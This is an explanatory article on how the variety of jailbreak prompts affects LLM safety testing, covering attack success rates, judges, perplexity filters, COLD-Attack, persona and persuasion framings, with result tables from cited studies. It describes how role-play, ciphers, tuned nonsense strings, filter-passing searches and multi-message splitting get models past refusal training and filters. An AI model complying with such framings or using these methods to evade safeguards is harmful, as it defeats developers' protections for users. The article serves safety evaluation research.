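# Diversity of Jailbreak Prompts and Its Role in Safety Assessment

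## What a jailbreak test measures

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a language model produce content that its safety training or its developer's policy requires it to refuse. Researchers write such prompts in large numbers to test how reliably a model refuses, and they usually report the result as a percentage called the attack success rate. The prompts vary widely. Some read like ordinary letters, while others look like random symbols, set up a scene with characters, run to many pages, or are written in cipher. Companies and auditors use attack success rates to judge whether a model is fit for release, so it matters whether a rate measured with one kind of prompt holds for the other kinds.

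Models learn to refuse requests through training. The first and longest stage teaches a model to continue text, and after that stage alone it may continue a request for help with fraud as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) says that models often have a "refusal mechanism" after this safety training, meaning that they identify a request as harmful and decline to carry it out. Many developers also add filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes in its account of the International AI Safety Report. A test of a commercial product may therefore measure the model and its filters together, while a test of a downloadable model without filters measures only the effect of training.

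The model has learned from examples when to refuse, so a request unlike those examples may get through. Users can still obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A jailbreak deliberately exploits this weakness. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, a document from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to get around safety constraints while the model is in use. The definition excludes tampering with a model's training data.

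A jailbreak prompt has two layers. The first is the seed request, the plain harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and the second is whatever disguises or surrounds it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write this as P_j = T(P_harm), where P_harm is the seed request, T a transformation and P_j the finished jailbreak prompt. Sometimes both layers are visible, as when a tester puts a story around an unchanged request. In a translated or enciphered prompt, no word of the seed request survives, so only someone who knows how the tester made the prompt can see both layers.

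### From seed requests to a score

A jailbreak test starts from a list of seed requests, and two lists recur in the literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, holds 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a language model wrote these instructions. Many later studies have reused AdvBench, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues still took their 50 requests from it in October 2026 for *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. HarmBench, released in 2024, holds 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, 110 of them with an image. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the behaviours by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies.

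In the procedure that Maple and colleagues set out, the tester first sends the seed requests without a jailbreak and records how the model responds. This baseline shows whether there was any refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. It can also reveal that some requests on the list aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier study in which models had "failed" on 31% to 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak. They found that many of the requests were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

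Next, a person, a program or a second language model transforms each seed request into one or more jailbreak prompts, which the tester sends to the same model under the same settings. The settings matter because most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then decides whether the response counts as harmful help. Xu and colleagues show the judge the response and the seed request but not the jailbreak prompt, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the original intent is hard to recognise. The crudest judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues object that an attacker wants useful information, which a response can lack even when it doesn't refuse.

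Nguyen and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate depends on the scoring method. They translated their 50 requests into four languages that are rare in training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried the translations on three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. They also read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

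The last step is to calculate the attack success rate (ASR), the share of seed requests, or of attempts, for which the model gives the harmful help. These two ways of counting can produce very different results. Suppose a tester sends each of 50 seed requests ten times, and the model complies exactly once on 25 of them. The ASR is 5% by attempts (25 out of 500) but 50% by seed requests (25 out of 50). Mazeika and colleagues divide successes by the number of test cases for a given behaviour, while Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any response to it passes the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the word "attack" is misleading, because published rates generally give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

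If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1% and K is 392, this probability is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a 2023 study had compared its own method's success rate on the best of 392 responses per request, 89%, with a rival method's rate on a single response, 31%, and concluded that its own method was more effective. Nguyen and colleagues produced a similar increase without a jailbreak. In their baseline, the older model Llama 2 gave harmful help on none of the 50 plain requests, according to the stricter judge. When they collected 100 responses to each request, the rate rose to 50%.

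An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate of a probability. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this probability has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as success, which population of requests the seed requests represent, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The kind of prompt is one of those conditions. A tester who uses only role-play prompts has estimated how often role-play works on those requests, and any claim about the model's safety in general needs further evidence.

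### Hazard category, mechanism and attribute

People sort jailbreak prompts in several ways, including by hazard category, attribute and mechanism, and often confuse these. For example, a prompt might have two characters in a play discuss how to word a deceptive letter to a bank customer. Its hazard category, the kind of harm the request concerns, is fraud, whatever form the prompt takes. The seven headings of HarmBench, such as cybercrime and misinformation, are hazard categories. An attribute is a property that one can observe or measure in the prompt itself, such as its role-play framing, length, language or fluency. The mechanism is how the prompt gets the model to comply. The model may treat the letter as fiction, or the play may distract it from what the letter is for.

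Maple and colleagues separate hazards from attacks, which they class by mechanism, because one mechanism can serve many kinds of harm and several mechanisms can lead to the same harm. Attributes, which can be read off a prompt's text, also need to be separated from mechanisms, which are hypotheses about what happens when the model processes that text. A prompt may be long because it holds many worked examples of compliance or because it buries one request in pages of unrelated matter, and the model probably fails differently in each case. Conversely, a cipher and a rare language look nothing alike, yet both may work by keeping the model from recognising the request. Someone who sorts prompts by mechanism usually has to infer it from how the prompts are built.

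Confusing hazards with attributes can make a test look broader than it is. If a tester puts requests from all seven HarmBench categories into one role-play template, the results table will have seven rows. The test will cover a broad range of hazards, but its range of attributes will be about as narrow as possible.

### One request in four forms

Suppose a developer gives an assistant a made-up code word and tells it never to disclose the word to a user. The seed request is for the code word, and a tester can put that request in at least four forms.

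The plain question is one short sentence. In the role-play, the tester describes a scene and casts the assistant as someone with a reason to say the word aloud. The long document contains the request as one small task among many, within several pages of dull office material. The coded message is the same question in a simple cipher, with a request for the answer in the same cipher.

All four prompts have the same goal and, if disclosing a secret counts as a hazard, the same hazard category. Their attributes differ, and their mechanisms may differ too. A program can judge the responses by searching for the code word, but it has to decipher the fourth response first, or it will record a successful attack as a refusal. Changing the form of a prompt can therefore affect the judge as well as the model, even when the secret is only a made-up word.

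In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), the attempts to extract a secret key included a direct request, a request hidden inside another task, and a request in a different alphabet or language. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, built 500 scenarios in which a model holds confidential information and may release it only to a user who supplies the right password. A program checks each answer for the exact text of the password and the information. They put the unauthorised request in four ways: plainly; inside a fixed template that combines a fictional and educational framing with orders to comply; with an added string of characters that a search algorithm had tuned (GCG); and in the words of a second language model that kept revising the request (PAIR). For each of five of their twelve models, the table gives the percentage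 of unauthorised requests on which the answer contained neither the password nor the information.

| Model | Plain request | Template | Tuned string (GCG) | Revised wording (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 99.4 | 50.6 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 85.8 | 11.8 | 83.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 79.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100.0 | 40.4 | 99.8 | 95.8 |

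Four of the five models look nearly perfect on plain requests, so a tester who used only those would have missed most of what the other columns show. GPT-4o's results are less impressive than they seem. When Sam and colleagues put the correct password into the template, the model should have released the information, but it did so only 37.8% of the time, compared with 83.4% for a plain request with the password. They suspect that it learned in training to refuse anything resembling a known jailbreak. A tester cannot tell from the ASR alone whether a model understands the rule or is refusing because of the prompt's format.

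These results are from 2025, and the models tested have since been superseded. The columns do not compare attributes cleanly, because the template mixes several of them. Sam and colleagues also tuned the GCG and PAIR prompts on LLaMA-3 8B and reused them on the other models, which may explain some of the high figures on the right.

### Two readings of one claim

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) make the case for varied testing in the abstract of *COLD-Attack*. They write that for a comprehensive assessment of a model's safety, "it is essential to consider jailbreaks with diverse attributes", such as contextual coherence (how well the added text fits the surrounding text) and variations in sentiment and style. They use this point to motivate a method of generating prompts with chosen attributes.

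The claim that jailbreak results depend on the attribute tested can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, the same model has different attack success rates (ASRs) for different attributes, such as role-play and coded messages. On the strong reading, a model's score on one attribute is a poor predictor of its scores on the others. The weak reading can be true while the strong one is false. If every model in a group had an ASR for coded messages that was half its ASR for role-play, the results would differ, but anyone who knew the role-play figure could calculate the other, and the second test would be redundant. The strong reading requires more than a difference in results. For example, it would be supported if the models ranked differently from one attribute to the next.

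Which of the two Gemini models in the table is safer depends on the prompts. Under the template, Flash-Lite leaked in 12.2% of cases and Flash in 59.6%; under the revised wording, Flash-Lite leaked in 20.4% and Flash in 4.2%. But Qwen-3 8B comes last in every column, and GPT-4o comes first or ties for first in every one, so a tester could have learned a fair amount about those two from a single column. A score on one attribute can therefore be partly informative about the others, but measuring how much would take many models and many kinds of prompt.

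If only the weak reading holds, it may be enough to test with one kind of prompt, name it, and correct for the known difference. No correction is available under the strong reading, so the tester has to try the other kinds. Maple and colleagues add that when the mix of attacks changes between an earlier and a later test, a better score may reflect the new mix rather than an improvement in the model.

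Evidence for either reading has to come from tests that vary the attribute while holding the seed requests, the number of attempts and the judge constant. Even a constant judge may not be enough. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge can make more mistakes on responses to one kind of jailbreak than to another. Nguyen and colleagues' translated requests ranked first among eight attacks when the judge searched for refusal phrases and last under the stricter judge, with the same models and requests.

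## Fluency and contextual coherence

Jailbreak prompts vary in fluency. Some read as ordinary prose, while others end in a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that no person would write. Researchers usually measure fluency with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Contextual coherence is a separate attribute that describes how well added text fits its surroundings. Fluency matters in safety testing largely because developers can install filters that reject improbable text, and these filters are more likely to block unreadable jailbreaks than readable ones.

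### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it. For a text x of n tokens, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define perplexity as

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) ),

where the sum runs over all n tokens. One can get the same result by multiplying the probabilities, taking the reciprocal and then taking the nth root. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0025, the reciprocal is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5. On average the model was about as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from four or five equally likely ones. If the last token had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would be about 25, so a single strange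 token can move the score of a short text a long way.

The effect is much weaker in a long text. Adding 20 tokens of nonsense with a perplexity of 5,740 to 180 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity of the whole text to only about 35. Some filters therefore score a short window that moves along the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter with a 16-token window in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used an eight-token window in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

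The score also depends on the model that computes it. Boreiko and colleagues argue that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, and they replace the language model with a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of text. With this method, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through is 38,276. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier filter that used a language model, and its best threshold for nonsense strings was near 1,000. A perplexity figure therefore means little without the name of the scoring model. The "perplexity filter" in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) adds up odd characters, non-Latin letters and signs of encoding, and despite its name computes no probabilities.

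### Why coherence needs its own measure

The sentences "The library opens at nine. Copper conducts electricity. My cousin has sold the boat." are each fluent, but they don't form a coherent paragraph. Perplexity captures some of this incoherence, because a language model assigns a low probability to "Copper" after a sentence about a library. But the remaining words in each sentence are fairly predictable once it has begun, so the change of topic has little effect on the average.

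Researchers can measure coherence directly in several ways, but each has flaws. One is embedding similarity. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the tester calculates how closely the two embeddings align as vectors. The score is high when the passages share a subject, but also when the second merely repeats the first, and it may barely distinguish "lock the door" from "unlock the door". *COLD-Attack*, by Guo and colleagues, averages the embeddings of individual tokens, so word order does not affect the score.

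Coherence can also be measured by computing the perplexity of the joined text, or by checking whether the model finds the added passage more probable when given the preceding text. These measures catch a sudden change of subject better than similarity does, but they give good scores to repetition and stock phrases, and a bad join affects the score less in a longer text, just as a nonsense string does. Human raters can notice contradictions or changes of purpose that the similarity and probability measures miss. But they are slow, and they need a rule for what counts as a fault, since an abrupt change of subject that would be odd in a letter is normal in a list of errands.

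Guo and colleagues checked coherence with BERT, an older language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows another. BERT classified 88% to 98% of their added passages as a plausible next sentence, depending on the model under attack. This is modest evidence of coherence, because a shared topic may be enough to pass the check. Several of the passages they print also break off mid-sentence, probably because each had a fixed length of 20 tokens, and a human rater would have noticed this immediately.

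### COLD-Attack's constraints and settings

Most attack methods start from a way of writing prompts and then report how fluent the results are. Guo and colleagues reverse this and state the desired attributes first. Their problem is to find a text y such that

c_i(y) = 1 for every i = 1, …, m.

Each indicator c_i equals 1 if y meets the i-th requirement and 0 if it does not. The first requirement is that the attack succeeds, and the second is that the text is fluent. A prompt that fails either one does not solve the problem. Other requirements can be that y keeps the meaning of the seed request, expresses a given sentiment, or fits a given position in a longer text.

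The notation scores each requirement as 0 or 1, but fluency and similarity are matters of degree, so someone has to decide where 0 becomes 1. The method that produces the prompts also trades one requirement against another. Guo and colleagues therefore also report how many of the finished prompts met their intended requirement. Testers can use that figure to check whether a set of prompts has the attribute it is labeled with.

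They apply the formulation in three settings, which can serve as test conditions. In the earlier example, the seed request x asks for the made-up code word that the assistant must not disclose. In the continuation setting, the tester keeps x and adds a sentence y that follows naturally from it. In the paraphrase setting, y replaces x and asks for the code word using different wording. In the insertion setting, a third text p follows, such as an instruction to answer in a table, and y must connect x to that instruction.

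The settings test different defences. A system that cuts off the end of a prompt would remove a continuation but not a paraphrase, which has no separate part to cut. Coherence is hardest to achieve with insertion, because y has to fit the text on both sides.

The paraphrase setting also shows that fluency alone did not make the prompts succeed. Guo and colleagues compared the paraphrases found by their search with GPT-4 paraphrases that were not designed to jailbreak a model. By a standard similarity score, the two sets were about equally close in meaning to the seed requests. Across four models, the paraphrases found by search succeeded on 74% to 90% of requests, and GPT-4's succeeded on 4% to 24%.

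### What the 2024 results show

Guo and colleagues ran their main tests on 50 AdvBench requests and four open-weight models from 2023, all since replaced by newer ones. The table compares their results in the continuation setting with those for nonsense strings tuned by GCG search. Success is the percentage of requests for which GPT-4 judged that the response carried out the harmful request. Perplexity is measured with Vicuna.

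| Model | Plain request: success | Nonsense string: success | Nonsense string: perplexity | Fluent continuation: success | Fluent continuation: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 30 | 92 | 822 | 86 | 33 |
| Guanaco | 26 | 84 | 407 | 84 | 31 |
| Mistral | 4 | 42 | 814 | 90 | 26 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 68 | 5,740 | 66 | 25 |

On Llama 2, nonsense strings worked on 34 of the 50 requests and fluent continuations on 33, although their perplexities differed by a factor of more than 200. Readability seems to have made almost no difference there, but 50 requests are too few to establish that the two rates are equal. The true difference could plausibly be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The fluent rate is more certain because Guo and colleagues repeated that part of the test on all 520 AdvBench requests and got 67%.

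The comparison favored COLD-Attack, which produced eight candidates for each request, from which GPT-4 picked the one with the most harmful response, while GCG produced a single string. The models also ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When Guo and colleagues later restored the system prompts, the success rate of fluent continuations fell to 38% on Llama 2 and 64% on Mistral, but did not fall on Vicuna.

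The near-tie on Llama 2 does not extend to the insertion setting, where an output instruction follows the attack. There, fluent bridges succeeded on 80% to 88% of requests, depending on the kind of instruction, while nonsense strings succeeded on 42% to 52%. Fluency can thus appear to matter little or quite a lot on the same model, depending on where the added text is placed.

#### Positive and negative wording

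Guo and colleagues also steered the sentiment of their paraphrases by requiring words such as "joyful" or "anxious". The percentages below again come from GPT-4's judgments on 50 requests.

| Model | No sentiment required | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| Guanaco | 78 | 56 | 80 |
| Mistral | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Llama 2 | 74 | 58 | 40 |

Negative wording did better than positive wording on Mistral and Guanaco, and worse on Llama 2. Guo and colleagues conclude that the influence of emotional wording depends on the model. In their text, they report a 14-point gain from negative wording on Guanaco, but the figures in their table differ by 24 points.

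That discrepancy matters with samples this small. If wording made no difference, a 24-point gap between two sets of 50 would arise by chance about 1% of the time, but a 14-point gap (such as 80% against 66%) would arise about 11% of the time. The 30-point gap on Mistral is very unlikely to be chance. The 18-point gap on Llama 2 would arise about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence on its own that positive wording works better there. The evidence that the two models differ is much stronger, since their gaps go in opposite directions and are 48 points apart. These calculations treat the two sets as independent, although both used the same requests. A request-by-request comparison would be more sensitive, but the published table does not give the results needed.

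Compared with paraphrases under no sentiment requirement (first column), negative wording did not raise success on Mistral and raised it by only two points on Guanaco. The gap between negative and positive wording on those models is therefore mostly due to positive wording lowering success. On Vicuna and Llama 2, success was lower with either sentiment than with none. One possible reason is that each extra requirement leaves the search fewer prompts to choose from. If so, part of the effect comes from the method rather than the sentiment.

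Only 70% of the positive prompts for Guanaco and 76% of the negative prompts for Llama 2 had the intended sentiment. The data support the claim that, with this method, the effect of sentiment words differed between at least two models, but they do not show that anxious prompts are more dangerous in general.

### What a perplexity filter changes

Suppose a developer puts a perplexity filter in front of Llama 2, with a threshold of 100 on the scale that Guo and colleagues used. If each prompt's perplexity is close to the average for its type, the filter will block almost all the nonsense strings and let through almost all the fluent continuations. A tester who has only the nonsense strings will report an attack success rate near zero and may call the system safe, even though the fluent continuations would succeed about 66% of the time on the same requests.

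Lowering the threshold would not help much. Guo and colleagues tried thresholds between 20 and 60, and most of their continuations still passed at 60. A threshold of 60 is already strict, because some of the plain AdvBench requests score above 100. A filter that rejects short, grammatical requests like those would probably reject many harmless ones too.

In 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a prompt filter on Vicuna with 100 harmful requests. The filter blocked every prompt that ended in a nonsense string and none of the fluent ones. It reduced the success rate from 32% to zero for prompts with the nonsense string, and from 74% to 72% for fluent prompts. The difference between 32% and 74% is weak evidence about the effect of fluency, because a single nonsense string was used for all 100 requests, while a search built a separate fluent prompt for each. The filter's effect on each kind of prompt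 is more informative. The block rates were identical on Llama 2, because the filter inspects only the prompt.

The search in this experiment assembled the fluent prompts from a pool of 30 ready-made sentences by adding, dropping and replacing sentences. Each sentence was fluent, but the procedure did not require one to follow from another. The prompts still succeeded often, which suggests that a weakly protected model like Vicuna can fail even when the prompt is not coherent. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed did not measure coherence, and sentences written for the same purpose may be fairly coherent in any order.

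A filter that responds to meaning is much less sensitive to fluency. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. It blocked 98% of the prompts with the nonsense string and 96% of the fluent ones, reducing the attack success rates to zero and 3%, respectively. However, when a second language model kept rewriting the prompts, 19% of the attacks succeeded despite the guard.

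#### Nonsense written to pass the filter

A perplexity filter blocks nonsense strings produced by a search that ignores the filter, but a search restricted to strings the filter accepts can still succeed. Boreiko and colleagues tested 300 HarmBench requests on ten models, with a filter set to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. The success rate of unmodified nonsense attacks fell to about zero. When they restricted each search to strings the filter would accept, GCG succeeded 24% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 36% without the filter. A stronger method, which places a string found by random search inside a fixed template, fell from 82% to 63% on the same model, but only from 89% to 82% on average across the ten models. PAIR, in which a second language model writes readable prompts, averaged 13%.

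A string can pass this filter and still be unreadable, because the filter checks only whether neighbouring tokens often occur together. Passing the filter is therefore different from being fluent, and testers have to report which of these applies to their prompts.

A stricter filter reduces the success of these adapted attacks but also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues set the filter to pass 95% of ordinary text, the random-search method struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. Even the lenient setting rejects text in some languages far more often than in others. When the same 300 requests were translated, it rejected 0.3% in English, 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. A translated jailbreak that fails against such a system may therefore have failed because of the filter rather than the model's training.

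### Fluent jailbreaks and current models

Perplexity filters have fared badly against jailbreaks written by hand. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) examined 28 handmade attack methods on Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, and found that perplexity essentially performed "reverse detection". The suggested explanation is that the jailbreaks had low perplexity and harmless prompts had relatively high perplexity. This is plausible, since real users type fragments, misspellings and bits of code, while people who write elaborate scenarios tend to use full sentences.

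In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested six newer open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, many of them role-plays or hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records across five thresholds. A cruder token-ratio check run alongside it stopped 803 of those records, while 346 were successful jailbreaks.

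The zero result is less striking than it looks, because the 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, each run on six models at five thresholds. Pratap and colleagues also define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a perplexity detector could hardly have caught them. The result does show that such prompts are easy to find in public and that getting past this kind of filter requires no special search.

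A prompt that gets past a filter must still persuade the model to comply, and most of these models refused. Without any defence, four of the six refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. A widely circulated fluent prompt may well resemble examples that developers have since used to train their models. The four resistant models did worse when Pratap and colleagues spread the request over four polite messages. They gave harmful help in 5% (OLMo 3.1), 21% (Gemma 4), 35% (Qwen 3.6) and 76% (DeepSeek-R1) of monitored conversations. Each message in such an exchange can be fluent and harmless by itself, so measuring the fluency of single messages would detect little.

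The difference between fluent and nonsensical prompts still matters for a system that relies on a perplexity filter, because a test with ready-made nonsense strings will make the system look safer than it is. There is little evidence on whether the difference matters for current models without such a filter. Pratap and colleagues used only fluent prompts, and Alotaibi and Ahmed used models from 2023. The newest models that Boreiko and colleagues attacked belong to the Llama 3 family of 2024, and for those models a prompt's unreadability predicted very little about its success. Without the filter, GCG strings succeeded on 1% to 24% of requests, depending on the model, while the random-search strings in their template succeeded on 94% to 97%.

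## Role-play, fictional settings and persuasion

Many fluent jailbreak prompts that people write by hand put the seed request inside a frame, such as a character for the model to play, a story, an account of who is asking and why, or an argument that the model should help. Testers often call all of these "role-play", but each changes a different part of the prompt, and a model may refuse one and comply with another.

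### Four framings

A persona changes what the prompt says about the model. In the code-word example, the tester might tell the assistant that it is a gatekeeper who greets every visitor with the word. A common explanation for why this works is "competing objectives", a term that *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) traces to work from 2023. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and here it cannot refuse without dropping the character it was told to play. Annotators identify a persona by looking for a sentence that gives the model a name, job or personality. Ordinary products also give models personas, so a persona alone doesn't make a prompt a jailbreak.

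A fictional or hypothetical setting presents the events as imaginary. The model may keep its own identity, but the prompt asks for the code word as something a character says in a story. Novelists have good reasons to write about crime, so the request can pass for creative work. The annotator checks whether the prompt uses this framing. The judge has the harder task of deciding whether the story contains information that would work in real life.

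A user may claim a purpose or authority, for example by saying that they are a security auditor and need the code word for an inspection. Some requests are acceptable from certain people, and the model usually cannot check who is asking. A model that complies may still have its refusal training intact and may be applying a sensible rule to a false premise. An annotator can check whether the prompt contains a claim about the user, or about how the answer will be used, that would justify the request if it were true.

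Persuasion adds reasons or pressure to a request. Giarrusso and colleagues list six kinds, including repetition and appeals to logic, emotion and urgency. They suggest that models learn patterns of social influence from the human dialogue in their training data. To identify persuasion, the annotator can cover the request and check whether the remaining text argues for granting it.

Annotators could easily confuse these framings, for example when a prompt contains the word "expert." Telling the model that it is an expert creates a persona, a user who says "I am an expert" claims authority, and saying that experts approve of the request is persuasion.

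Published taxonomies group these framings differently. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, put a claimed research purpose in the same family as role-play and fiction, but put a claim to be an administrator in a separate family, "privilege escalation". One prompt can also use several framings, so it is safer to record each as present or absent than to choose a single label. Giarrusso and colleagues allowed for combinations when they labeled 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 students had tried to jailbreak a small model.

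### GUARD's eight characteristics

Role-play can be divided further. *GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight characteristics in 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a public collection of handwritten jailbreaks, based on which words occurred most often and in what contexts.

| Characteristic | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Introduction and naming | The character's name or identity, and the reason for the name |
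| Capabilities | The range of tasks the character can perform |
| Examples of capability | Sample tasks that illustrate those abilities |
| Information handling | How the character processes information, including any filtering |
| Flexibility and denying limitations | What limits the character has, and where it may depart from them |
| Response format | A required layout or opening for the answers |
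| Obligation and information generation | A duty to reply and to supply information |
| Reminder of capabilities | A way of bringing the model back when it forgets the role |

A prompt need not have all eight characteristics. If an annotator marks each as present or absent, there are 255 possible combinations with at least one present, and a test built on a single template covers one of them. Some of the characteristics don't depend on role-play. A prompt can specify a format or require an answer without naming a character, so a tester may attribute a successful attack to the persona when the format caused it.

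One could find out by removing one characteristic at a time and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Jin and colleagues instead used the list to write new prompts. Their program stores fragments of old jailbreaks under the eight headings and draws a new combination. One language model turns the fragments into a coherent scene, a second scores the target model's reply, and a third suggests changes, for up to ten rounds. Because the program favours fragments that occur often, its first drafts probably resemble the prompts that people had already published.

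### Tests of personas and persuasion

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early, large-scale test of personas. For each of 43 categories of harmful content, GPT-4 wrote one question, five personas likely to go along with it, and three prompts for each persona. Each model tested gave three responses to every prompt, for a total of 1,935 per model. A GPT-4 judge classed 42.5% of GPT-4's responses as harmful, 35.9% of Vicuna's and 61.0% of Claude 2's.

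Without a persona, the shares were 0.23%, 0.23% and 1.40%. The size of the effect is clear from the shares alone. Shah and colleagues describe the change on GPT-4 as a 185-fold increase, but the 0.23% baseline is two harmful responses out of 860, so one more or one fewer would have changed the multiple greatly.

The effect is harder to interpret because some of the questions were mild. One asked how someone might spread their perspective widely, which a model can answer harmlessly without refusing. The harmful intent came from the persona, an "aggressive propagandist". For such questions, the low baseline is little evidence of refusal, and the test measured how much a persona changes what a model says. This may be why promoting xenophobia had the highest rate, an average of 96.3% across the three models. The figures were also biased downward, because the judge missed about a third of the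 harmful responses in a sample that Shah and colleagues checked by hand.

A few months later, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, studied persuasion separately from personas and imagined scenes. They drew on social science to list 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups, from expert endorsement to threats and false promises. They then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a plain request using a named technique. A GPT-4 judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

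The rewrites succeeded on more than 92% of requests within ten trials on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 22% success rate per trial would be enough to reach 92% in ten.

Later tests still use this list. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), a method for building safety benchmarks, applied the five most effective of the 40 techniques to 200 HarmBench requests, producing 1,000 prompts. Choosing the techniques that worked best on older models makes the test demanding but leaves the other 35 untested.

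#### Seven principles on the same requests

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, ran a more controlled comparison. They had an uncensored language model rewrite each of the 520 AdvBench requests seven times, once for each of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence: authority, reciprocity, commitment, social proof (pointing to what others do), liking, scarcity and unity (shared identity). They sent the originals and the rewrites to six open-weight models.

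A request counted as a success if any of its seven rewrites worked, whereas the original was tried only once. To correct for this, the middle column of the table uses the earlier formula for repeated attempts to estimate the success rate if each original request had been tried seven times. The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. Differences in difficulty can only lower the expected rate, so the column gives the highest success rate to expect from seven independent tries. All figures are percentages of requests.

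| Model | Plain request, one try | Plain request, seven tries (at most) | Any of seven persuasive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4 | 77.9 | 71.7 |
| Llama 2 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 | 20.0 | 79.0 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4 | 81.4 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 29.4 |

On Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, the persuasive rewrites did better than seven plain tries would be expected to, so the rewriting itself helped. On Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, the extra tries alone might account for the whole increase. The published "gains" of 56% to 97% don't show this difference between models. They are also hard to interpret because Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam divided each increase by the persuasive rate instead of the plain one.

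The success rates come from searching the answers for refusal phrases. A second measure rated how informative the harmful answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.011 to 0.106 on Phi-4 but only from 0.019 to 0.079 on Llama 3, even though nearly half the requests to Llama 3 counted as successes. Averaging over failed rewrites may explain part of that gap, but the low score is still a reason to doubt that half the requests yielded useful help.

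The order of the principles, ranked by how informative the answers were, varied by model. Authority came first on Gemma 3 and Phi-4. It came last on Llama 3, while reciprocity came last on the other five models. This is some evidence for the strong reading of the claim about attributes, at least within persuasion, because a tester who tried only appeals to authority would get a poor idea of Llama 3's weaknesses. But the ranking uses only average scores, and small differences could have decided some places.

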